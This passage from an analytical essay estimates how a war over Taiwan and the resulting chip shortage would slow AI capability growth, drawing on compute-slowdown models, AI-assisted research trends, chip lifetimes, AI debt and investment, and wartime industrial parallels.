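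METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* puts the latest doubling time at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models.

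The latest pace is hard to estimate because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What happens when compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how the time horizon would respond to slower growth in compute. Their model has two equations:

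Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

In the equation for the time horizon Y, C is the compute used to train a model and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If better methods give the same result with half the compute, A has doubled. The product AC is the effective compute, which the function F converts into a time horizon.

In the equation, dA/dt is how fast algorithms improve, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much discovery speeds up when researchers run more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the number of researchers because they assume that experiments are the bottleneck.

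Taking logarithms in the equation for Y turns the product AC into a sum. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

where g_C and g_A are the growth rates of training compute and algorithms, and γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more effective compute.

Dividing the equation for dA/dt by A shows that the growth rate g_A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This ratio rises as experimental compute grows and falls as new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate g_E, the two effects eventually cancel out, and algorithms improve at the steady rate g_A = (λ/β)g_E.

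Suppose also that training and experiments each take a constant share of all research compute, which grows at rate g. Then g_C and g_E both equal g, and

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

If γ is constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant because both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In a version of their model where human researchers also contribute to progress, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, provided the number of researchers keeps growing.

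To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but were trained with much the same methods, so A stays roughly fixed while C varies. For most of the models, the team estimated time horizons from scores on other tests. If γ is constant, a log-log graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

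The 30 data points fit this prediction fairly well. Once each combination of family and test had its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). Correcting for models with an inefficient balance between size and training data raised this to 95 percent. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gave a time horizon nearly three times as long.

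However, two families are a small sample, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top. If extra compute brings smaller gains at larger scales, a slowdown would cause longer delays than the simple model predicts. The test also covers only the direct effect of training compute. It provides no evidence that improving algorithms requires growing amounts of compute for experiments, which is the more disputable half of the model.

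Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute keeps growing quickly until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would first complete one-month tasks at a 50 percent success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years. Longer tasks are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must happen after compute growth slows.

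These dates are only illustrative, and they now seem too late because progress has recently accelerated. An agent with a 16-hour time horizon needs about 3.4 doublings to reach a month of working hours. That would take two years at the old pace but only one year at the most recent pace. If AI improves faster before a war, fewer milestones will be left for the war to delay.

### A 90 percent cut in new chips

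A war would slow compute growth far more abruptly than OpenAI's spending plans would. A compute stock of 100 units that normally grows 2.3-fold a year would gain 130 units in the next year. Destroying Taiwan's fabs would probably stop roughly 90 percent of those new chips from arriving in the first year, so the stock would gain only about 13 units.

The model uses logarithmic growth rates, so compute now grows at about 15 percent of its usual rate (ln 1.13 / ln 2.3). If research compute grows as fast as the total stock, the time horizon also grows at about 15 percent of its usual rate. Its doubling time then lengthens from seven months to about four years, or from three and a half months to about two years.

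The result depends little on how fast the stock was growing before. Stanford HAI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year would mean a gain of 230 units in normal times and 23 after the cut. Growth would then be 17 percent of its usual rate, and the stock would take about three years and four months to double instead of seven months.

The size of the cut matters much more. If half of the new chips still arrived, the stock would gain 65 units and grow at about 60 percent of its usual rate, so its doubling time would rise only from seven months to about a year.

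### Where the rule breaks down

This rule wrongly predicts that the time horizon would never rise again if compute stopped growing. Researchers could still keep running experiments on their old chips. The rule fails because it assumes that algorithms have already settled at their new growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that settling takes only months while compute grows at its current speed. It takes years if compute barely grows.

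For a fixed amount of experimental compute, the equation for algorithms has an exact solution. After t years, A has grown by a factor of

(1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is now the growth rate of algorithms just before compute stopped growing. With β = 1, algorithms gain the same amount every year instead of multiplying by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms used to improve about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g equal to ln 3.5, or 1.25.

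| Years after compute stops growing | If algorithms still improve 3.5-fold a year | If they depend on experiments, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2 | 12-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 3 | 43-fold | 4.8-fold |

Both inputs are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly improvement runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If β is 0.5, meaning that ideas get harder to find more slowly, the three-year gain rises from 4.8-fold to 8.3-fold. If β is 2, it falls to 2.9-fold.

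The same numbers give a more realistic forecast for the time horizon. The table starts from the seven-month doubling time, a slope of 0.45 and an agent that can do tasks that take a person two working days.

| What happens over three years | Growth in time horizon | Two days become |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms grow as before | 35-fold | 71 days |
| Compute stops growing, but algorithms still improve 3.5-fold a year | 5.5-fold | 11 days |
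| New chips fall by 90 percent, and algorithms depend on experiments | 2.6-fold | 5 days |
| Compute stops growing, and algorithms depend on experiments | 2.0-fold | 4 days |

The simple rule overstated the slowdown from the 90 percent cut. Over three years, the time horizon would double every two years or slightly more on average, rather than every four. It would grow by about 55 percent in the first year, because researchers would start with a large stock of chips and many easy ideas left to test. By the third year, growth would be down to about 25 percent and still falling.

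Even so, progress slows severely in every case where compute stops growing. The difference between 11 days and 4 days depends entirely on whether algorithms can keep improving at their old rate without more compute for experiments.

### Did better algorithms need more chips?

At first sight, recent AI progress seems to owe more to algorithms than to chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of all AI progress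 to algorithms.

OpenAI's records of how well its models predict text after only the first stage of training seem to support this view. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of the progress between the two models came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason.

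All these estimates come from years in which compute was growing fast, so they may not hold without new chips. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, then after three years a fixed compute stock could do the work of one 216 times as large, and a chip shortage would be a minor problem. If progress in algorithms depends on experiments and β is 1, the same starting rate gives only a 6.4-fold gain over three years of fixed compute.

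Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This can be true even when training runs are small, because training the final model takes only part of a developer's compute. In one of their calculations, Whitfill and colleagues assume that the final training run takes a tenth of research compute and experiments take the rest. For example, a developer might test 1,000 ideas, each with a hundredth of the compute needed for the final model, and keep the 20 that work. The experiments would use ten times as much compute as the final training run. The finished model would seem to have needed few chips, but the developer could not have found its methods without a great many.

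Reasoning models also use more chips after training, because they write much more text for each answer. Epoch AI lists greater use of compute at this stage among the changes that coincided with the recent acceleration. Some of the progress that seems to come from better methods may therefore come from using more compute for each answer.

The best evidence that AI progress can speed up without extra compute comes from Anthropic. METR investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that most of it was due to AI.

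However, compute can keep growing without growing faster, so Anthropic's progress could still have depended on its usual supply of new chips. METR's finding also concerns only training compute, and experiments may have used a growing amount of other compute.

Tadepalli makes this second criticism in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). As AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. After allowing for this, Tadepalli reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than 50 percent. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't easily check what it did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

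Developers with far fewer chips can sometimes stay close behind the leaders because they can copy methods that the leaders needed many chips to discover. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a rival that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying. This figure comes from fitting the model to an assumed scenario, not from measurements. If a war left the leaders short of chips too, they would discover fewer new methods for others to copy.

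Recent algorithmic gains therefore probably did need growing compute, though nobody has measured how much. A decisive counterexample would be a leading developer whose algorithms kept improving at the old rate while its compute stayed flat for several years, but this evidence includes no such case.

### Could AI researchers replace missing experiments?

More research labour could make up for some of the missing experiments, because researchers could choose them more carefully and waste fewer. Human researchers are scarce and take years to train, but AI could add labour quickly. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

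(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If an AI developer's research compute normally grows 2.3-fold a year, losing one year of growth would make its progress about 31 percent slower than it would have been. To make up for this, the developer would need about twice as much labour, from people and AI combined, as it would otherwise have had. After three lost years, it would need almost eight times as much.

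Estimates of how much labour AI already adds vary widely. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. If these estimates were accurate and the trend continued, AI could easily make up for several years of missing chips.

Other evidence points to a much smaller effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. By Tadepalli's formula, the answer about compute implies that researchers get only about a third more labour from the agents, and the answer about staff implies about two-thirds more.

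The numbers probably differ so much because coding is only one part of research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March 2026. But they completed only a quarter of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

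The formula may also overstate how well labour can replace chips. It implies that enough researchers could make up for almost any shortage of chips, but at some point they would have more good ideas than they could test. AI agents that do research also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In a shortage, these agents would compete for chips with the experiments they were supposed to replace.

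### When AI does most of its own research

The effect of AI labour could become much stronger once AI can do nearly all the work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period from the point when AI fully automates software engineering to the point when it surpasses the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period according to

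dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the developer's compute, x is the share it uses for capabilities research, and φ(F) is the research productivity of AI with capability F. Productivity rises tenfold over the period as capability improves, so each improvement speeds up the next. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a developer needs four times as much compute to do research twice as fast. With compute doubling every six months, the period takes 18 months.

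Gan uses the model to study rules for slowing AI down, but the same equation shows what would happen if the supply of chips stopped. A developer needs a fixed total of research capacity, √(xK) summed over the months, to make the same progress as in the original period. With growing compute, the developer reaches that total in 18 months.

| Compute during the period | Length of the period |
|---|---|
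| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| Stops growing at the start | 32 months |
| Stops growing at the start, and research share rises from 50 to 95 percent | 23 months |
| Stops growing after 12 months | 19 months |

Losing all new chips at the start would cause a 14-month delay, which is long but much milder than the slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If the supply stopped a year later, the delay would be only about a month, since most of the necessary chips would already be in place.

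These results depend heavily on the assumption that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. If it were directly proportional to compute, and the period still took 18 months with normal chip supplies, losing all new chips at the start would extend it to about five years. How strongly AI speeds up research makes little difference. Changing this would alter the total capacity needed, but fixing the normal length at 18 months cancels out the effect.

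Gan assumes the 18 months based on work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and that period has not yet started. OpenAI's measurements suggest that people are still central to research. But AI could easily take over most of that work before a war in 2030, and is less likely to do so before a war in 2027.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of compute will not soon limit the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusion that it saw no significant bottleneck in training or experimental compute at Anthropic for the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, and presumably expected Anthropic to keep receiving new chips. *METR Time Horizons* describes a view among some people in AI companies that progress comes largely from buying more chips, and will slow when growth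 in spending becomes unaffordable after 2030. On that view, a war would bring that slowdown forward by several years.

### Taking chips from customers

A developer that can't buy new chips can still give its researchers more of the chips it has. In Gan's scenario, 50 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. If the developer cut off its customers completely, it could give capabilities research 95 percent, which is 1.9 times as much compute as before, and that research would go about 38 percent faster.

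A developer that moved all the chips serving its customers to research would replace about nine months of normal growth in the compute stock, but it could do this only once and would lose all its revenue from those customers. A company that depends on lenders probably couldn't go that far, though a government might pay it to do so. Moving half of those chips would speed up research by about 20 percent.

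Better methods would let developers free some chips without turning customers away. If a new version of a model needs half as much compute per answer, the developer can serve the same customers with half the chips and use the rest for research. Customers might ask for more answers if prices fell, but in a shortage the developer could keep prices high.

Developers could also move compute from experiments to training. If a developer normally uses 10 percent of its research compute to train its final model, raising this to 30 percent would triple the compute in the training run and, with a slope of 0.45, lengthen the model's time horizon by about 65 percent. Experiments would get 22 percent less compute, so later models would improve more slowly.

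Leading developers could gain even more compute by taking over chips from other companies. The progress of the best models depends on how much compute these developers have, not on the world total. If one developer raised its share of the world's chips from 10 to 40 percent, through mergers, rental or government orders, its compute would grow fourfold with no new production, which is equal to about 20 months of normal growth. Most other developers would fall far behind, but the most capable AI might improve almost as fast as before for a year or two.

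### How long existing chips would last

All of these measures depend on the old chips still working. Cloud companies often spread the cost of servers over five or six years, based on how long they expect the machines to be worth running, but the machines may work for longer. Companies replace old AI chips partly because new ones do more work for the same electricity. In a shortage, they would have no new chips to switch to, so they would run the old ones until they failed.

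Most of the chips would also be fairly new when the war began, so few would be likely to wear out in the first years of a shortage. In a stock whose computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year, about 57 percent of that power comes from chips less than a year old and about 81 percent from chips less than two years old.

Some existing chips would still fail, and repairs would be difficult because a fault in either the processor or its memory can make the whole packaged chip useless. Operators could take working parts from broken servers and run chips at lower power to reduce strain. If no new chips arrived, 86 percent of the stock would be left after three years at a failure rate of 5 percent a year, or 73 percent at a rate of 10 percent.

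Chip failures matter most when a few new chips are still arriving. With the 90 percent cut, a stock of 100 units gains 13 in a year. If 10 units also fail, the net gain is only 3, and compute grows at about 4 percent of its usual rate instead of 15 percent. AI research done by AI would be affected less. In Gan's scenario, losing 10 percent of the chips every year would lengthen the period without new supplies from 32 months to about 34.

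## Whether money would leave AI or pour in

A shortage of chips would not by itself give investors a reason to abandon AI. But a war over Taiwan would also cause a deep recession and bankrupt some of the companies that have borrowed to build data centres. Recorded AI investment could halve in the first year even if demand stayed high, because there would be so little hardware to buy. Premise 5 is therefore the weakest of the five. Investors would abandon AI only if the recession and the lenders' losses were bad enough to keep them away after chips began to return.

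### How deep the recession could be

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, more than the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. A confidential report that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned from McKinsey in 2022 gives an even worse estimate for the United States, according to Tripp Mickle's *New York Times* article *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

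| Source and scenario | World GDP | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, US-China war | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
| Bloomberg Economics, year-long blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics, higher tension without a major crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% |
| McKinsey, loss of Taiwan's chips | Not reported | −11% | −16% |

Bloomberg Economics first models the chip shortage. It assumes that factories cut output in proportion to the shortage, because they can't sell a car or a server that lacks an essential part. In the war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent. The model then adds a halt to all trade between the United States and China and disruption at ports from Japan to Southeast Asia. If an industry loses both chips and exports, the model counts only the larger loss. The model also includes a financial panic about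 as severe as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high and others too low. Bloomberg Economics counts a full year of fighting, although it thinks a few months more plausible, and it expects a real blockade to end well within a year. But it concedes that it may have assumed too mild a financial panic, because American share prices and capital spending depend so heavily on optimism about AI.

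McKinsey considered a narrower scenario, in which companies could not get chips from Taiwan, yet it found a larger loss for the United States. Its method is not public, but the most likely explanation is that it assumed each missing chip would stop more production. Bloomberg Economics itself finds that a war would cost the world more than 15 percent of GDP if every industry that depends on chips shut down completely. AllMind's *Taiwan conflict 'catastrophic' for China* summarises a German Marshall Fund study that also cites a lower figure of $2–3 trillion from the research firm Rhodium.

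Past recessions have done little harm to corporate research. American companies spent only about 4 percent less on research in 2010 than in 2008, and spent more in 2020, during the pandemic, than in 2019. Investment in buildings and equipment is less stable and fell by roughly a sixth in 2009. Venture capital fell by about 80 percent between 2000 and 2003, after the dot-com crash, because investors had lost faith in the companies themselves.

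Most AI spending now goes on buildings and equipment, so a recession would cut it more than it would cut an ordinary research budget. But even a recession twice as deep as that of 2008 would probably not halve AI spending unless something also went wrong within AI.

### Data centres without chips

The risk is in AI companies' debt. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that these companies were raising money in ways that were "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one place more likely to spread. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds that year. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts their total financial exposure at more than $4 trillion. The Bank thought these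 financing arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue.

A blockade would delay most unfinished data centres at the same time, and the missing chips would hurt their owners first. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that most AI debt had paid for buildings rather than the servers inside them, and that this debt usually ran for more than ten years. An empty data centre earns almost nothing, and its tenant may be free to leave. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) reports that one hedge fund turned down a deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late. In September 2026 Oracle gave notice that it would postpone payments if a large data centre in New Mexico was delayed, arguing that the delay was beyond its control.

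Loans for chips might do better, although lenders currently like them least because they fear that the chips will be obsolete before the borrower has repaid. Infobae describes portfolios of these loans on sale at steep discounts. But if no new chips were coming, the old ones would keep their value for much longer. Chips that were already installed would then be good collateral, while lenders who had financed a building still waiting for its chips might be left with an empty hall.

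The weakest borrowers are companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow to buy chips and then rent them out. CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade* reports that CoreWeave bonds issued in June 2026 at a yield of 9.6 percent were yielding nearly 15 percent by November. At the higher rate, a company that had to replace $10 billion of debt would pay about $540 million more in interest each year. Nvidia supports some of these companies, for example by agreeing to buy cloud capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. A war would leave Nvidia with few chips to sell, which would weaken it along with the companies it supports.

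Falling share prices would also cut off the money that AI companies raise by selling new shares. Alphabet raised almost $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The Bank of England has modelled a scenario in which American shares fall 45 percent over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. In that scenario investors only lower their expectations of AI, whereas a war would also bring a recession and a shortage of chips.

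The danger from debt is growing. JP Morgan analysts think borrowing could pay for $4.1 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2030, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. By 2030, Arizona should be able to replace more of Taiwan's chips than in 2027, but far more lenders would also be exposed if a war broke out.

### What happened when lenders pulled back

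Lenders grew nervous in the autumn of 2026, a mild test of whether they could stop the AI build-out. Riskier AI companies went a month without selling any new bonds. Banks tried to sell data-centre loans or insure themselves against losses on them. Hock Tan, head of the chip designer Broadcom, warned that money could become a greater obstacle than chips or electricity, according to Xataka's *El nuevo cuello de botella de la IA no son los chips*.

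The largest cloud companies kept borrowing anyway. By mid-November they had issued $296 billion of bonds, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year, and the bank raised its 2027 forecast to $440 billion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* adds that the extra interest on their ten-year bonds had risen by only about half a percentage point. Spending plans also barely changed, as *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, compared with $720–745 billion in July.

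In those months, lenders abandoned the weakest AI companies without causing an AI winter. This is poor evidence of what would happen in a war, because chips kept arriving and the main share indices fell by only about 4 to 6 percent.

A supply cut would also remove much of the largest companies' need to borrow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that five of them were on track to spend more on capital investment than their businesses brought in during the third quarter of 2026. They would stop paying for servers if deliveries stopped. A recession would reduce their income from advertising and cloud services, but with hundreds of billions of dollars unspent, they would not depend on frightened bond investors.

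### Why investors might stay

A war would make existing chips scarcer and more expensive to rent. Even without one, rents rose 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 chip and 35 percent for the older H100 between January and October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The six-year-old A100 also cost more to rent than at the start of the year. These figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and so has an interest in good news, but they fit the general shortage. AI shares were falling in October while rents were far above their January level, so a stock market slump does not mean that customers have stopped wanting compute.

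AI services also have paying customers. In March 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $19 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $25 billion. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, argued in the Taipei Times that the Iran war would hurt the owners of data centres more than these developers, which could postpone training new models and keep selling existing ones. A chip shortage might have the opposite effect, because the owners would hold a scarce asset while developers that rent would face higher bills when their contracts ended.

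That revenue is still small compared with the cost of the build-out. The two companies' combined March revenue would cover about 6 percent of what the four largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. Their revenue could keep existing models running through a war, but it could not repay lenders who had counted on several more years of rapid growth.

Buyers could afford to pay far more to have chips made, because manufacturing is a tiny part of the cost of a data centre. According to the Bernstein analysis in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, foundries receive only 3–4 percent of the money spent on one. If Intel or Samsung charged five times the usual price, the data centre would cost about 12–16 percent more. Most buyers would accept that, so money would pour into any foundry able to make AI chips, but output would still be limited by the foundries' capacity.

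### Whether governments would fill the gap

War might also persuade governments that AI could decide the outcome. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a scenario in which leaders reach that conclusion during the fighting and start secret programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. It also predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, which could delay AI progress even as spending on it grew.

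The claim that war speeds up technology relies mostly on programmes that could get the materials they needed.

| Second World War programme | Scarce input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Uranium ore and copper | A Belgian company had already shipped rich ore to New York, and the Treasury lent silver to replace copper |
| American penicillin | A good growth medium for the mould | A cheap by-product of maize processing greatly raised yields |
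| American synthetic rubber | Natural rubber from Asia | New plants replaced most of it within about three years |
| German jet engines | Nickel, chromium and cobalt | Engines entered service but often lasted only 10 to 25 hours |
| German synthetic fuel | Crude oil | Plants made fuel from coal until Allied bombing crippled them in 1944 |

Rubber is the closest parallel. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber. The government paid for new factories, and annual output of synthetic rubber rose from fewer than 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the United States had plenty of the oil and alcohol it required. New fabs, by contrast, would need machines that only a few companies in the world can build. German jet engines show another possible result, in which a country at war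 puts great effort into an advanced technology but has to use inferior materials.

Governments could pay for replacement fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association's old estimate was $350 billion over three years, or about $117 billion a year, and governments could afford even twice that in a major war. Replacing all private AI investment would be much harder. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, whereas the four largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 was equivalent to more than 2 percent. A government that also had to replace ships and missiles would probably fund fewer AI projects.

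The US government could help AI projects without spending much, by deciding who gets the chips. In 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars so that factories could make weapons. During the Korean War, Congress gave the president power to put military orders first and to allocate scarce materials. Similar measures today could move leading-edge production from phones to AI processors, or require cloud companies to give most of their compute to one or two developers. Private investors might then hold back because they could not be sure of controlling what they had paid for.

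A small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave an 18 percent chance that a war would bring advanced AI sooner, so its traders mostly doubted that the military effort would outweigh the loss of chips. The market is weak evidence because it had only 15 traders and no clear way to settle the bet, but the wartime programmes support the same conclusion. Governments would probably spend more on AI but get less progress for the money.

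### The investment test in numbers

Whether all this would halve investment depends on how much of the money goes to servers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. Servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of ownership, which is more than their share of the initial cost, because they wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings.

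The share of the initial cost can be worked out roughly. Epoch AI counts 24 percent of the price of servers and networking as a cost each year, and 13 percent of the price of the facilities. If S is the price of the servers in billions of dollars, and everything else counts as facilities, then

0.24S = 0.6 × [0.24S + 0.13(38 − S) + 0.9]

This gives S ≈ 20, or 53 percent of the initial cost. Treating networking separately raises the figure slightly, so 55 percent is a reasonable estimate.

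Suppose companies were investing $100 billion a year in AI data centres before the war, $55 billion of it in servers. The table shows what they might spend the following year.

| What happens | Servers, $ billion | Everything else, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of servers arrive at the old price, and construction continues | 5.5 | 45 | 50.5 |
| 10% arrive at twice the price, and construction continues | 11 | 45 | 56 |
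| 10% arrive at twice the price, and half of construction stops | 11 | 22.5 | 33.5 |
| 50% arrive at 1.5 times the price, and construction continues | 41 | 45 | 86 |
| No shortage, but companies order 60% less of everything | 22 | 18 | 40 |

A 90 percent cut in chips would thus almost exactly halve investment, even if every company wanted as much compute as before. Higher prices would offset only a little of the drop. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by economists at the US International Trade Commission that a major disruption could raise American logic chip prices by 59 percent. If server prices rose that much, the total in the first case would be about $54 billion. If companies also stopped half their construction, server prices would have to rise fivefold to keep the total at $50 billion.

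Something similar has already happened on a tiny scale. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. An investor who saw only the lower figure might have thought Microsoft was losing enthusiasm for AI.

The other common measure, investment in AI companies, could fall too. Developers raise much of their money to pay for compute, and they would need less if there was none to buy. But they might still raise large sums to outbid one another for existing chips, so investment is a better, though imperfect, guide to whether investors have lost interest.

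### Does a halving for lack of chips deserve the name?

The American car industry went through something comparable. Factories built 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941 and fewer than 200 in 1943, because the government had turned the plants over to war production. Civilian sales and output collapsed, but Americans had not lost faith in the car, and by 1949 factories were making more than 5 million a year.

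By the same reasoning, the first four cases in the table are not AI winters, even though the fall in one of them is bigger than in the case where companies order 60 percent less. The Straits Times article on Taiwan's chokehold predicts that a serious disruption would bring the AI investment boom "screeching to a halt". That is probably right about how much companies could spend, but it does not address whether they would still want to spend it.

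The distinction gets harder to defend as the shortage goes on. If supply recovered to 40 percent of its prewar level after three years and servers cost twice as much, companies would spend $44 billion on servers, and total investment would be at least two-thirds of the old level even with half of construction still stopped. That recovery requires the money to still be available. If the money and the engineers had gone elsewhere, the field would be smaller when chips became available again. The clearest test would come when the shortage ended. A quick rise in orders would mean there had been only a slowdown, while unsold chips would mean a winter had begun sometime during the war.

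### Whether the United States or China would recover first

China would probably regain its normal supply of new AI chips sooner than the United States because it would have less to replace, but the United States would probably still have more compute for years.

The case for China rests on its factories. The essay on Taiwan war timelines argues that Chinese chip production would be hard to stop without bombing the fabs, and that they might well survive a war with other causes. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, the chip shortage cuts Chinese factory output by 30 percent, compared with 65 to 75 percent in chip-using industries elsewhere.

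The case for the United States rests on the chips it already owns and on production in Arizona and at Intel. According to the essay, China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and a war would almost certainly end American chip sales to China and bring a crackdown on smuggling. The American economy would also shrink less than China's in every serious scenario, leaving more money for rebuilding.

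Suppose American companies have 75 units of compute and Chinese companies have 15, a lead of 5 to 1. Over the next three years the Americans obtain 10, 20 and 30 more units, when they would normally have bought at least 100 a year. Chinese factories supply 5, 7.5 and 11 units. The American lead then shrinks to about 3.5 to 1. If the war also stopped Korean memory production and the Americans obtained only 15 units over the three years, the lead would shrink to 2.3 to 1. The last figure assumes that China could still find enough fast memory for its own chips, which is doubtful if Korean supplies stopped for everyone.

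A peace settlement could change the balance between the United States and China more than either country's factories could. The essay warns that if Taiwan's fabs survived, Washington might loosen its export controls or give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML in return for an end to the fighting. American leaders who did not yet think AI was decisive might see this as a small concession, or even as a new market for American companies.

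## Which conflict scenarios would amount to an AI winter

Of the five conflicts considered here, only a wide war between the United States and China would probably bring on an AI winter by cutting off chips. An invasion confined to Taiwan would cause a severe slowdown that might turn into a winter. A quarantine or a six-month blockade would do much less harm. A war scare could cause a winter without interrupting chip shipments, but only if it kept investors away for more than a year.

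One set of illustrative numbers can describe all five. The world starts with a compute stock of 100 units, which would normally grow 2.3-fold a year, to 230 after one year, 529 after two and about 1,217 after three. If a conflict leaves the stock at S after three years, then compute is behind its old trend by

3 − ln(S/100) / ln 2.3 years.

For example, if only 13 units arrive in each of the three years, S is 139 and compute is about 2.6 years behind.

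AI itself falls behind by somewhat less, because researchers keep finding better methods. The table's delays for the three severe cases are estimates from the compute-slowdown model, assuming that the time horizon would otherwise double every seven months and that algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

| Conflict | Effect on chips | Stock after three years (trend 1,217) | AI delay after three years | AI investment | Verdict |
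|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week quarantine | Output dips slightly | 1,215 | Days | Hardly changes | No lasting effect |
| Six-month blockade, fabs intact | Taiwan loses seven months of output | 740–1,150 | 1–7 months | About 30% below plan for a year | Short slowdown |
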